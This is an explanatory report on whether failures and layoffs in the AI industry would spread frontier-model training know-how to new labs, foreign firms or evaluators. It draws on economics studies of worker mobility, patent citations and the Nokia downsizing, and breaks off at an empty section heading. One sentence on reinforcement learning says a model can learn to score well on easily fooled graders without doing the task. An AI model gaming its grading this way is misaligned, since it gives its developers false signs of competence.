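# How industry shakeouts spread frontier AI know-how to new actors

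## What frontier training know-how is and what a shakeout does to it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do in December 2026. Training such a model takes chips, electricity, data, money and people who know how to do it. Much of what these people know is unpublished, either because their employers keep it secret or because nobody has managed to write it down. When AI companies fail or lay off many of their staff, these people may take their knowledge to new labs, to foreign firms, to groups that release models for anyone to download, or to the institutes and evaluators that examine AI companies. Economists and sociologists have studied this kind of movement in other industries for decades, but in AI it is mostly still a question about the future.

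### Knowledge that people cannot fully write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of such knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), starting from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say which features they recognized. Polanyi explained that a skilled person relies on many small clues while attending to the whole, and often loses the skill briefly when focusing on the clues, as a pianist stumbles when she starts watching her fingers. "Tacit knowledge" is now the usual name for knowledge that people use but cannot fully write down, and that they learn mainly by practice or by working with someone who has it.

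In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how much this mattered in a working science. Canadian defence researchers had announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and laboratories in Britain and elsewhere were trying to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and described the results in *The TEA Set* (1974) and his book *Changing Order* (1985). He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, or by learning from a go-between who had never built one. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch, usually over some time, with people who already had a laser running, and a few with good contacts failed anyway.

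The trouble was partly that the builders did not know which details mattered. The length of one electrical lead turned out to be critical, and people who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right without realizing it. Secrecy also contributed. One scientist admitted to Collins that he told other laboratories the truth, though not the whole truth.

The laser study is good evidence that contact with experienced people can be necessary even when the design is public, but it is a poor guide to how much contact AI would need. AI might need more, because a small group could build a TEA laser on a bench, while a frontier model needs thousands of chips and a large staff. But an AI engineer today can download working code and finished models, which convey far more than a physics paper did in 1970, and this might reduce the need for contact.

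### What training know-how consists of

Training know-how is the practical knowledge, partly tacit and partly secret, that people need to train a frontier model. Much of it concerns data. A language model first learns from trillions of words, and engineers have to decide how much should be code, mathematics, books or ordinary web pages, what to throw out as junk or duplicates, and whether to save the best material for the end. They test these choices on small models, then must judge which results will hold on a model a thousand times larger.

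That judgement has a partly mathematical form, the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted their results to a curve:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants, which a lab estimates from cheap runs and then uses to forecast an expensive one. Anyone can read the formula, but using it well is harder. When Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce part of the work in *Chinchilla Scaling*, they found that one set of the published constants did not fit the data they had reconstructed from the paper's charts. A team that had copied those constants would have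 planned its big run using the wrong curve.

Big training runs also go wrong midway. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), who trained Google's PaLM model, saw its error jump on about twenty occasions during the largest run. They fixed this by going back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump, skipping the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and carrying on. The same batches did no harm at another point in training, so the data alone was not to blame. The team knew the fix worked but only partly understood why, which is close to Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge.

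Frontier training know-how also includes keeping a run going when hardware fails. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training run on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours. Meta's engineers still kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time. Engineers have to find the faulty part, replace it and restart the run within minutes, and a lab that does this badly pays for thousands of idle chips.

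Newer models also learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Someone has to build the tasks and the programs that grade them. In one common method, the model tries each task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, none beats the average and the model learns nothing, so the tasks have to be ones the model solves only some of the time. The grading programs also have to be hard to fool, or the model will learn to score well without doing the task.

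Finally, experienced staff know what did not work. Labs seldom publish their failures, and an idea that helps a small model but not a large one can waste months of computing time. Staff who have seen such an idea fail at scale can warn others, which may save them a great deal of wasted work.

### Secrets, skills and routines

These pieces of know-how spread in different ways. Some are secrets that one person can state, such as the proportions of a data mixture or the fact that a promising idea failed. A secret can pass in a single conversation, and the listener keeps it even if the speaker never joins the listener's company. Such secrets can spread without mass layoffs, because one departure or indiscreet conversation is enough.

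Some know-how is personal skill that isn't recorded in any document, such as an engineer's ability to look at a training run that is going wrong and guess the cause. A new employer can acquire this skill only by hiring the engineer, who can then slowly teach it to colleagues who work beside her.

A routine is shared across a team. The Meta engineers kept their run going through hundreds of failures because their monitoring software, spare machines, night shifts and handover habits worked together. No one engineer could have rebuilt that routine alone, and part of it was in software that Meta owns. If the engineers leave for ten different employers, each employer gets one person who remembers how the routine worked. To get the routine itself, a buyer has to take on nearly the whole team, as in an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff.

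A wave of layoffs should do the most to spread skills, because it puts many skilled people on the job market at once. It should do the least to spread secrets, which leak anyway, and it may break routines rather than spread them.

### A market fall without a frontier shakeout

A shakeout is a period in which many firms in an industry fail, merge or shed staff within a few years. It can happen without a fall in share prices. The United States had more than 200 car makers around 1909 and only a handful by the early 1940s, but the industry's output grew many times over during the first twenty years of that decline. A market fall is a drop in share prices. It doesn't eliminate jobs by itself, but it can start a shakeout by making it harder to raise money, so that firms that spend more than they earn have to cut staff, sell themselves or close.

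As of early December 2026 the AI industry has had the market fall. At the frontier it has not had the shakeout.

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, lost 25% over October and November and ended November 35.5% below its June record, though it was still up 33% for the year (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost a quarter of its value in November alone. The worst of the selling came just after the US midterm elections, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres, and higher interest rates had already made borrowing harder for smaller firms (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Nvidia dropped another 7.36% on 4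 December (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*, 2026).

The firms most obviously in danger are neoclouds, which rent out computing power. Many have borrowed heavily to buy chips. Shares in two of the best known, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell by half or more in the month after 6 October, and the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, Reuters reported. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* used "shakeout" to refer to these companies, not to labs. If a neocloud fails, its data centres will probably change hands at a lower price and keep running, according to an expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026). The engineers it let go would know how to keep thousands of chips working, but few would know how to mix data or design a training run.

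Among companies that make AI products, the failures so far have been small or far from the frontier. The best known is the chatbot service Character.AI, which declared bankruptcy in October. InternetUA's *Кладовище ШІ* ("AI graveyard", 2026) lists Yupp, a site for comparing models, and Huxe, an audio app from former developers of Google's NotebookLM. Relay, which automated office tasks, closed in August after OpenAI, Google and others added similar features to their own products (Сизов, 2026, *Кладовище штучного інтелекту*), and its staff joined Google's Chrome team. The Indian coding start-up Rocket.new will close on 31 December after a fundraise collapsed (Faisal, 2026, *Rocket.new to Shut Down on December 31 After $40-50 Million Fundraise Collapses*). Most of these firms built products on models that others had trained, so their former staff have little frontier training know-how to spread.

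The frontier labs are still raising money, though on very different terms. Anthropic sold about $81bn of shares in November, the largest stock market debut on record, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. Its revenue was $16.2bn in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6bn in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). It lost $104bn in nine months, but much of that was a one-off charge. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, put its quarterly operating loss at $567m. OpenAI's was $13.5bn.

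OpenAI is the more exposed of the two. It is on course to burn $45bn of cash this year and another $40bn next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In September it hoped to raise $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it now wants no more than $20bn at $1.25tn and has delayed its stock market debut to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A company that can ask for those sums is not failing, but OpenAI depends on investors' patience in a way that Google, with its advertising profits, does not.

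Job cuts have come closer to the frontier than bankruptcies have. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* noted that by late 2025 the largest technology companies had laid off tens of thousands of people, partly, some observers thought, to pay for AI. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the new group building its most advanced models, according to press reports at the time. This is the closest thing so far to a frontier layoff on that scale, but it was a reorganisation at a rich company that kept hiring. Investors are also still funding new ventures. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2bn for a start-up with 43 staff, according to Financial Times reporting listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page.

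### What a crash might do

Forecasts of a real crash mostly reason from earlier ones. In the dot-com boom, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. Several went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value. Later companies used the cable cheaply. Most important for the spread of know-how, many skilled developers were also left looking for work, at salaries that start-ups could now afford, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*

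Experts disagree about whether an AI crash would leave behind anything as useful as the cable. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that AI data centres may last only three to five years and suit few other purposes. The historian Margaret O'Mara thought the data centres would be worth something in the long run. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, whose view appears in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would let newcomers challenge the giants, who could afford the latest ones. Transformer likewise expects the bargains to go to investors and AI companies with enough cash to survive the crash. It adds that the loss of other investors' money would probably delay the most advanced systems overall.

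If that is right, displaced researchers would find work most easily at the companies that were already ahead, and their know-how would become more concentrated. But Kshirsagar's argument concerns rivals to the leaders, and a group content to work a year or two behind could do a lot with old chips at a tenth of the price. China might also be hiring when Silicon Valley was not. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China is less exposed to a crash because more of its investment goes into using AI in factories and public services than into frontier models for their own sake.

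Both articles predate the 2026 sell-off, and some of their numbers are out of date. Transformer cited an investor's estimate that AI companies would need $160bn in annual revenue, more than ten times what they had at the time, to break even on their 2025 equipment spending. He later doubled that estimate. Anthropic alone has since taken in about a tenth of the lower figure in six months. Spending has risen too, so a crash remains possible, but it would now hit an industry with large and fast-growing sales.

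However many people it puts out of work, a shakeout spreads frontier know-how to new actors only if five conditions all hold. People who have the know-how must lose or leave their jobs (release). They must go to an employer that lacked it, and rival frontier labs mostly have it already (destination). They must still be useful enough after changing employers (portability). The new employer must have the chips, data, money and colleagues to apply what they know (use). Finally, the employer must end up with more than it would soon have had anyway through ordinary job moves, publication, copying or theft (comparison).

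## How economists measure know-how that moves with workers

Three of those conditions, portability, use and comparison, depend on how much knowledge a worker brings to a new employer. Nobody can observe this directly, so economists look for its effects. Some use patents to check whether the new employer starts to build on the worker's earlier inventions. Others check whether the employer starts to get more output from the same staff, equipment and materials. Most of this research covers people who changed jobs because a firm wanted them and they wanted to go, and people who lose their jobs in a shakeout may differ from them.

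### Patent citations

A patent lists earlier patents that bear on it. Applicants in the United States must disclose the relevant ones they know of, and the patent office's examiners add more. When an engineer moves from one chip maker to another and the new employer's patents start citing her earlier ones, researchers take this as a sign that she brought some of her knowledge with her. She may have passed it on without writing it down. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, compare this to a doctoral student who cites his adviser's papers but got the ideas from working with the adviser.

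Much of the early work concerned semiconductors. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, examined where the patents citing important semiconductor patents came from. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, an unusually large share came from nearby, but other regions showed no such pattern. When they traced patent holders from firm to firm, they found that knowledge stayed local where engineers often switched employers but seldom left the region. Silicon Valley fits that description well. According to AnnaLee Saxenian, a historian of the region, its electronics firms lost more than 35% of their employees in an average year in the 1970s, and small firms lost as many as 59%. But its engineers also knew each other socially, so some of the knowledge may have travelled without anyone changing jobs.

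Engineers who change employers can also carry knowledge between countries. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, searched patent records for engineers who had patented for US chip firms and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. They found 78 likely matches by name and kept 28 after removing false matches. These engineers had filed 72 patents before moving and filed 82 afterwards. For each patent that an engineer cited after the move, they picked another of similar age and technology that the engineer had not cited. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's old employer more often than the comparison patents did.

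Korea received no US semiconductor patents in 1983 and 386 in 1997, while Taiwan went from none to 267. The 28 engineers' own patents were a small part of that growth. If the engineers mattered as much as Song and colleagues heard in interviews at the firms, it was mostly because their new coworkers learned from them.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied when hired engineers are most likely to bring knowledge with them, using engineers who had left US firms for firms abroad. Transfer was more likely when the new employer was less tied to its past line of research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when she worked outside its core business. Moves abroad and moves within a country transferred knowledge about equally well. If this holds for AI, a newcomer to large-scale training could gain more from a recruit than an established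 lab would, as long as it can make use of her knowledge. National borders alone would also offer little protection.

Patent citations are a rough measure of knowledge flows, even for chips. Applicants include some citations to avoid lawsuits or clarify their claims, and examiners add many others, so the inventor may never have heard of the earlier patent. Researchers can also follow only people who patent both before and after a move. An engineer who becomes a manager and spends her time teaching others drops out of the data, although she may be transferring more know-how than anyone. Citations still track real flows of knowledge fairly well in large samples.

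The problem is worse for frontier AI because patents miss most training know-how. A company must publish an invention to patent it, and a lab has little reason to publish its data mixture when it could hardly tell whether a rival was copying it. Nobody patents a list of failed experiments or the ability to guess why a training run is going wrong. A patent study of frontier labs could therefore find almost no movement of know-how even if departing staff were taking a great deal of it with them.

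### The hiring firm's productivity

The alternative is to look at results. Economists start with a production function, an equation that predicts a firm's sales from what it puts in, and add a term for the knowledge its recruits might have brought:

log(sales) = a·log(materials) + b·log(equipment) + c·log(staff) + d·log(recruits' background) + other factors

The "background" term might be the productivity of the recruits' previous employers, or the number of specialists at those employers. If d is positive, firms that hire from employers with higher values on this measure sell more than would be expected from their own inputs.

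Denmark suits this research because government registers link workers to their employers each year. In *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), Stoyanov and Zubanov used such records to compare manufacturers that hired from more productive firms with those that didn't. The first group became more productive the year after hiring. The average firm's gain was equal to about 0.35% of annual output. The gain was larger when the recruits had more education, skill or time at their previous employer, and it lasted several years.

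Parrotta and Pozzoli (2012), in *The effect of Learning by Hiring on Productivity*, used Danish register data from 1995 to 2005 and focused on technicians and highly educated workers. They found signs of knowledge transfer in services as well as manufacturing, which gives some support for applying the idea to software. A working paper from Sweden's growth policy agency, *Productivity effects of knowledge transfers through inter-firm labour mobility*, compared firms that recruited from knowledge-intensive companies with firms that recruited only from other companies. The two groups differed in productivity and employment, and the researchers concluded that hiring from knowledge-intensive companies can make a firm more productive.

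Unlike patent data, this method can pick up skills and trade secrets that nobody recorded. But it doesn't show whether the recruits taught their colleagues something or were just good at their jobs. It would also work badly for frontier labs, which can lose billions of dollars a year while their models get better. A closer equivalent for a lab would be how capable a model it can train with a given amount of computing power, but outsiders rarely know enough about a lab's training runs to calculate this before and after a hire.

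### Good firms hire good people

A more basic difficulty with both methods is that successful firms can afford the best people, and the best people want to work at successful firms. If a well-run company hires a star engineer and then does well, it might have done well without her. Citations have the same problem. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of which inventors other companies hired away from IBM, found that better work was one of the things that made an inventor more likely to move. But rivals would have cited good work even if the inventor had stayed at IBM. A firm may also hire a specialist because it has already decided to enter her field, in which case it would soon have cited the field's main patents whoever it hired.

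Singh and Agrawal tried to isolate the effect of hiring. They took 3,976 US patents applied for between 1981 and 1990, each by a single inventor who later moved to another firm. They paired each one with a patent from the same year and technology class whose inventor did not move, then counted how many times per year the mover's new employer cited each patent in the pair, before and after the move.

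| Citations per year by the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Patents of inventors it hired | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that hiring an inventor makes a firm cite her work more than six times as often. But the firm was already citing it nearly three times as often as the comparison patent before she arrived. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group that the event did not affect:

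(0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246

Using the last column alone gives an effect of 0.0335, which is over a third too high. The researchers' preferred estimate, which also adjusts for each patent's age and for lasting differences between patents, is 0.0283 extra citations a year. That is a 202% increase on the starting rate of 0.0140, so the firm's use of the recruit's earlier inventions roughly tripled. The published version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), reports a 219% increase.

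These are large percentage increases from a low base. A hiring firm went from citing a given patent about once in 70 years to about once in 25. Still, the jump is hard to attribute to other causes. In the original sample, firms had begun to cite their future recruits' patents slightly more in the two years before hiring, which might mean that they were already moving into the field. Singh and Agrawal then matched the patents much more strictly, including on how often the future employer had already cited them. This left only 2,543 pairs, but the early rise disappeared, and the jump at the time of hiring was about the same, at 0.0296. However, the stricter matching excluded many of the most heavily cited patents, which may be the ones that hiring firms care about most.

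Even so, a firm might hire an inventor and take up her ideas in the same year for unrelated reasons. Singh and Agrawal therefore prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of an inventor's ideas rather than causes it. They also note that their figures apply to people firms chose to recruit, and that the next candidate would probably have brought less. This matters in a shakeout, where employers can choose from a large group that includes people nobody had tried to poach. Moves that neither side planned, such as those after a plant closes, would give a cleaner test.

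### How far the knowledge spreads inside the firm

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1991 that what an organisation has learned is in the heads of individuals, so researchers should ask which individuals have the knowledge. He warned against assuming that a firm knows something just because it has hired someone who does.

Because patents name their inventors, Singh and Agrawal could see who at the new firm was citing the recruit's old work. Of the 0.0296 extra citations a year, about 46% came from the recruit's own later patents, 22% from people who had already been her co-inventors, and 32% from everyone else in the firm. Eight years later, she still made more than a third of her new employer's citations to her old work, although the researchers had expected her share to shrink quickly as colleagues picked up her ideas.

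So a firm that hires an inventor benefits mostly because she can keep using her ideas there and a few close colleagues learn them. If she leaves soon afterwards, the firm probably loses much of the benefit.

How much this limits the spread of AI know-how depends on the size of the lab. Knowledge that stays among a recruit and her close colleagues may change little in a company with thousands of engineers, but in a new lab with 40 staff, those people could be the whole training team. Citations may also understate how far some kinds of knowledge travel. If a recruit knows a better way to filter training data, she can add it to the lab's shared code, and everyone who trains a model there will use it, whether or not they understand why it works.

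Inventors may reasonably choose not to share what they know, since teaching colleagues takes time they could spend inventing. Employees can also be reluctant to change their working methods for a newcomer when those methods fit closely together, according to Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*, an account of research by Pham and co-authors. Their computer simulation, in *When do firms learn by hiring* (2026), also suggests that struggling firms that hire aggressively may learn less in complex settings, because several recruits give conflicting advice. This isn't evidence from real firms, but a lab that hires researchers from five failed rivals, each with its own way of training a model, could face the same problem.

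A recruit can charge for what she knows if the firm needs her in order to use it. In 2025, the press reported that Meta was offering leading AI researchers packages worth $200m to $500m. Pay that high is consistent with valuable know-how staying with the person, but also with a shortage of talent. A shakeout would weaken researchers' bargaining position, as the dot-com crash did for software developers.

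### Two studies of AI workers

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, applied the productivity method to AI. They had 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023, compiled by the data company Revelio Labs, and searched job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". This gave them about 1.2 million AI workers. They then looked at 3,502 US public companies, of which 2,189 had hired such workers from other firms, and calculated an "AI pool" for each:

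AI pool = sum over source firms of (share of the source firm's staff who work on AI) × (share of the hiring firm's AI recruits who came from there)

Suppose a bank hires three AI workers from a retailer where 1% of staff work on AI, and one from a software company where 5% do. Its pool is the weighted average, 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5%, or 2%. This measures the share of staff working on AI at the recruits' former employers, not how many people the bank hired.

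When Wang and colleagues put the pool into a production function, its coefficient was 0.005, meaning that a firm with a pool twice as large had sales about a third of one percent higher, given the same inputs. This is less than earlier researchers found for ordinary IT workers, but AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with about 2% for IT. Adjusting for that difference, Wang and colleagues estimated that the AI effect was two to three times the IT effect. The coefficient fell to 0.002 when they also accounted for where the firms hired their other IT staff, so part of the apparent benefit of AI recruits may come from hiring from technically strong companies in general.

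The researchers' main claim is that how the recruits' old employer was run matters more than how much it spent on AI. They call a firm "lean" if it builds rough prototypes, tests them on users and revises them quickly, and "flat" if it has few layers of management. When they added measures of leanness and flatness, the plain AI pool no longer had a clear effect, and when they added both at once, only flatness did. They think this is because people in such firms do a bit of everything. An engineer who has built a model, tested it on customers and fixed what broke can do this again elsewhere, while a specialist from a rigid hierarchy may have seen only one step. In support, they found that recruits from flat and lean firms tended to have had broader jobs and got bigger pay rises when they moved. The firms that hired them also obtained patents and trademarks faster.

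The explanation is plausible, but the measure of flatness is odd. Wang and colleagues defined it as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, and counted at most 12 levels. A corporation with 120,000 staff and 12 levels then scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 staff and five levels scores 10, so the corporation counts as far flatter. The finding could partly mean that hiring from large companies is beneficial. However, the flatness variable in the paper's summary statistics never exceeds 12, the maximum number of levels. Employees per level would be in the thousands at a big firm, so the analysis may have used something other than the stated definition. Until someone clears this up, the result is weak evidence that staff from a small, improvising lab would bring more know-how with them than staff from a very large company.

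Selection could bias this estimate too, because the researchers compared firms within the same industry but did not follow changes within each firm. A well-managed company that both sells more and attracts people from AI-heavy employers would push the estimate up. To address this, they used differences in how strictly US states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining rivals. These laws affect whom a firm can hire but should not affect its sales directly. This method gave a slightly larger estimate of 0.007. But the states that make it easy to leave include California, whose AI engineers may be unusually good for other reasons. Excluding firms based in California made little difference, but that doesn't rule out the problem, since firms elsewhere also hire Californians.

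In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million records to map how AI workers moved between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of recruiting firms received 56% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73% in 2022. In their model, the number of AI workers a firm attracted rose more than in proportion to the number it had already hired, which was not true of other workers.

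If displaced researchers followed the same paths, a shakeout would send many of them to companies that already had plenty of AI staff. But newcomers could enter that group, at least while the industry was growing. In an average year, 27% of the most central US firms in the AI network lost that status, compared with under 10% for other kinds of work.

Li and colleagues also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's centrality was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the following year, after controlling for the size of its AI workforce. Recruits' knowledge might explain this, but so might reputation, since investors and engineers are both drawn to firms that seem increasingly successful.

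Both studies are mainly about companies that use AI, not the handful that train frontier models. The average firm in Wang and colleagues' sample had 16 AI workers, and their search terms included older techniques that a retailer might use to predict demand. They measured productivity only at public companies, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because both were still private. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central US firms in the 2022 network. The network data end that year, when ChatGPT came out and before most of the hiring that built today's frontier labs.

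The studies also provide little evidence about know-how going abroad. Wang and colleagues covered moves among US companies. Li and colleagues studied three markets, none of which includes China, and kept only moves between firms headquartered in the same market. A researcher's move from Google to a lab in Beijing would not appear in either network.

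## Who leaves a shrinking firm and where they go

In an ordinary year, an engineer changes jobs because another company wants her, and she usually goes alone. When a firm is failing, its best people may leave before any layoffs, and the rest may all start looking for work in the same week. Employers then have many candidates and less reason to bid for any one of them.

In *Employee Costs of Corporate Bankruptcy*, Graham, Kim and colleagues found from pay records that employees' annual earnings fell by 10% in the year their firm filed for bankruptcy, and that losses over seven years totalled about two-thirds of a year's pay. The losses were larger in thin labour markets, where few employers want a given skill. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the market for some training skills is thin even in good times. If several of those companies cut staff at once, a government institute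 might be able to afford people it cannot hire now, as start-ups could after the dot-com crash.

Employers may also suspect that a company has laid off its weakest staff. The economists Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz tested this in *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991) and found that white-collar workers took bigger pay cuts after layoffs, when the employer could choose whom to drop, than after plant closures, when everyone lost their job. A researcher from a lab that shut down completely might therefore find work more easily than an equally good one laid off by a lab that stayed open.

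### The best people tend to go first

Some of the clearest evidence on early leavers comes from Sweden, where for decades almost every young man took the army's enlistment tests. In *Talent in Distressed Firms*, Baghai, Silva and colleagues (2021) linked the scores to job records at 2,448 firms that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011, and paired each firm with a similar one that survived. They counted a man as top talent if his combined score for reasoning and personality was in the top 5% at his firm.

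In the last three years before bankruptcy, an average employee's chance of leaving in a given year rose by about 6.7 percentage points relative to the surviving firms. For top scorers, it rose by about four points more. The researchers describe top talent as 65% more likely to leave than the average worker, but this is roughly the ratio of the two increases, so it applies only to the extra departures as bankruptcy approached. Top scorers' overall rate of leaving differed from the average worker's by much less than 65%. The failing firms did not hire more top scorers to make up for the loss.

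Baghai and colleagues checked whether firms were pushing these people out to save money. They left out anyone who claimed unemployment benefit after leaving, and separately found no sign that firms were firing more of their top scorers. They also used a Swedish law that requires firms with more than ten employees to lay off the newest staff first. Top scorers were more likely than others to leave before their turn to be laid off.

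The researchers then looked at exporters that lost foreign income when the Swedish krona rose. Top scorers were more likely to leave afterward if their employer had a lot of debt, which suggests they were reacting to the firm's finances and not just to a bad year for sales. An AI lab could lose people in the same way after a failed fundraise, even if its research was going well.

The 65% figure is less certain than the general pattern. A 2016 draft by Baghai and colleagues, which used a somewhat different sample, gave a figure of about 30%. Half of the firms in the published study had 18 or fewer employees five years before bankruptcy, so "top talent" often meant one or two people. A test taken at age 18 also measures general ability, which is different from knowing how to fix a failing training run.

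According to the draft, as bankruptcy approached, people with long experience in the industry became relatively more likely to leave, while those with long experience in the company became less likely to. If the same holds for AI labs, the engineers who best understand a lab's own systems could be among the last to leave. Those who left tended to stay in the same industry and region and to join smaller and younger firms, so newcomers may gain from a failing firm well before it closes.

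American patent records also suggest that sought-after people leave declining firms. Haller (2022), in *Economic Crises, the Mobility of Displaced Inventors, and Regional Resilience*, followed 91,489 inventors at 110 US firms, including Kodak and Motorola, that closed, went bankrupt, restructured or merged with another company. She dated each firm's decline from when its number of inventors began to fall. About 25% of the inventors left during the decline and patented for another firm, and 17% had done so while their firm was still growing. More than half never patented for another firm.

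While a firm was growing, inventors with influential collaborators were less likely than others to leave. Once it was in decline, they were more likely to leave, though the evidence for this was weak. The number of collaborators was a much better predictor of who moved. Each additional co-inventor raised the chance of patenting elsewhere by about half a percentage point, or by 1.4 points when Haller counted only partners from the last five years. Inventors who patented more often, or worked in rarer or more varied fields, also found it easier to move.

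These contacts may have told the inventors about jobs or vouched for them. Good inventors may also have more contacts. Either way, the people most likely to leave a declining lab are probably those whom other labs already know.

About a quarter of Haller's inventors who moved to a new firm during a decline also moved to a new city, much the same proportion as in good times. Haller found that up to 70% of inventors patented again in some regions and as few as 20% in others. Inventors in Silicon Valley and Seattle did well, and inventors were less likely to leave cities with plenty of work close to their own field. Displaced AI researchers in the San Francisco area would have little reason to leave if employers there were hiring.

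Haller, like other patent researchers, could not track anyone who stopped patenting. Her firms also declined slowly, often over many years, and the Swedish firms began to shrink about four years before they failed. A lab that runs out of money could go from hiring to closing in a few months. Its best people would have less time to leave, so more of them would still be there when it closed.

### Where Nokia's staff went

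Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones until 2012, and in 2014 it sold its phone business to Microsoft. Finland's registers record what happened to the staff. The figures in the table come from *Knowledge Spillovers From Superstar Tech-Firms* (Ali-Yrkkö, Cherif and colleagues, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. "Specialists" are upper-level employees, including managers and researchers.

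| Year | Nokia staff in Finland | People who left | Specialists among leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 23,938 | 1,274 | 28% |
| 2008 | 25,265 | 1,598 | 45% |
| 2009 | 22,763 | 3,000 | 45% |
| 2010 | 20,810 | 2,752 | 55% |
| 2011 | 18,178 | 3,108 | 60% |
| 2012 | 12,961 | 5,454 | 53% |
| 2013 | 10,967 | 2,630 | 69% |
| 2014 | 6,955 | 4,386 | 88% |

(The paper's text gives the 88% as the figure for 2010, but the yearly numbers put it in 2014.)

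The table sorts people by occupation and doesn't show whether the best specialists left before the mediocre ones, so it can be consistent with the Swedish result even though specialists seem to have left last. Other staff made up most of the leavers until 2009, so specialists probably became a larger share of those who remained. The 2014 figure is a special case because more than 4,000 employees in Finland moved to Microsoft with the phone business that year, according to Ali-Yrkkö, Kuosmanen and Pajarinen (2022), in *Structural change in the ICT sector*. Their know-how went to another very large company. Microsoft scrapped the phone unit in 2016, according to Rouvinen, Breznitz and Pajarinen (2025), in *Nokiasta lähteneet ryhtyivät innolla yrittäjiksi ja bisnesenkeleiksi*, a brief on the entrepreneurs among Nokia's former staff.

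The IMF paper gives only a rough breakdown of where people went after leaving Nokia. About 25,000 left the company in Finland from 2008 to 2017. Slightly more than half went to other companies in the country, and the rest found work in the public sector or elsewhere.

The 2022 study has more detail on the 21,330 who left between 2009 and 2014. One year after leaving, 62% had a job and 23% were unemployed. Senior staff did much better than the rest, with 71% in work compared with 47%. By 2017 about 77% of the whole group had jobs. Most worked for companies, and those companies were of many kinds:

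- About 41% of the people whom companies had hired were in information and communications technology, mostly in services.
- About 41% worked for firms with at least 250 employees, and 33% for firms with fewer than 50.
- About 63% worked for firms more than ten years old, and only 5% for firms less than two years old.

These figures imply that little more than a quarter of the people who left Nokia were working for a Finnish technology company in 2017. The 5% understates how many joined start-ups, because a start-up that hired someone in 2012 was no longer new by 2017. Still, most people went to established employers, often in industries that had little use for knowledge of phones.

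Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues could not separate people who chose to leave from people who had to, because Nokia paid many of its staff to resign. Long-serving staff were slightly slower than newcomers to find work in the first year, perhaps because their severance pay gave them time. An AI researcher who took a year off would fall behind on new models and methods.

Finland is a small country that Nokia dominated, and no other employer there could have absorbed its phone engineers. AI researchers have more places to go, as long as the other labs aren't shrinking too.

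### After the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023

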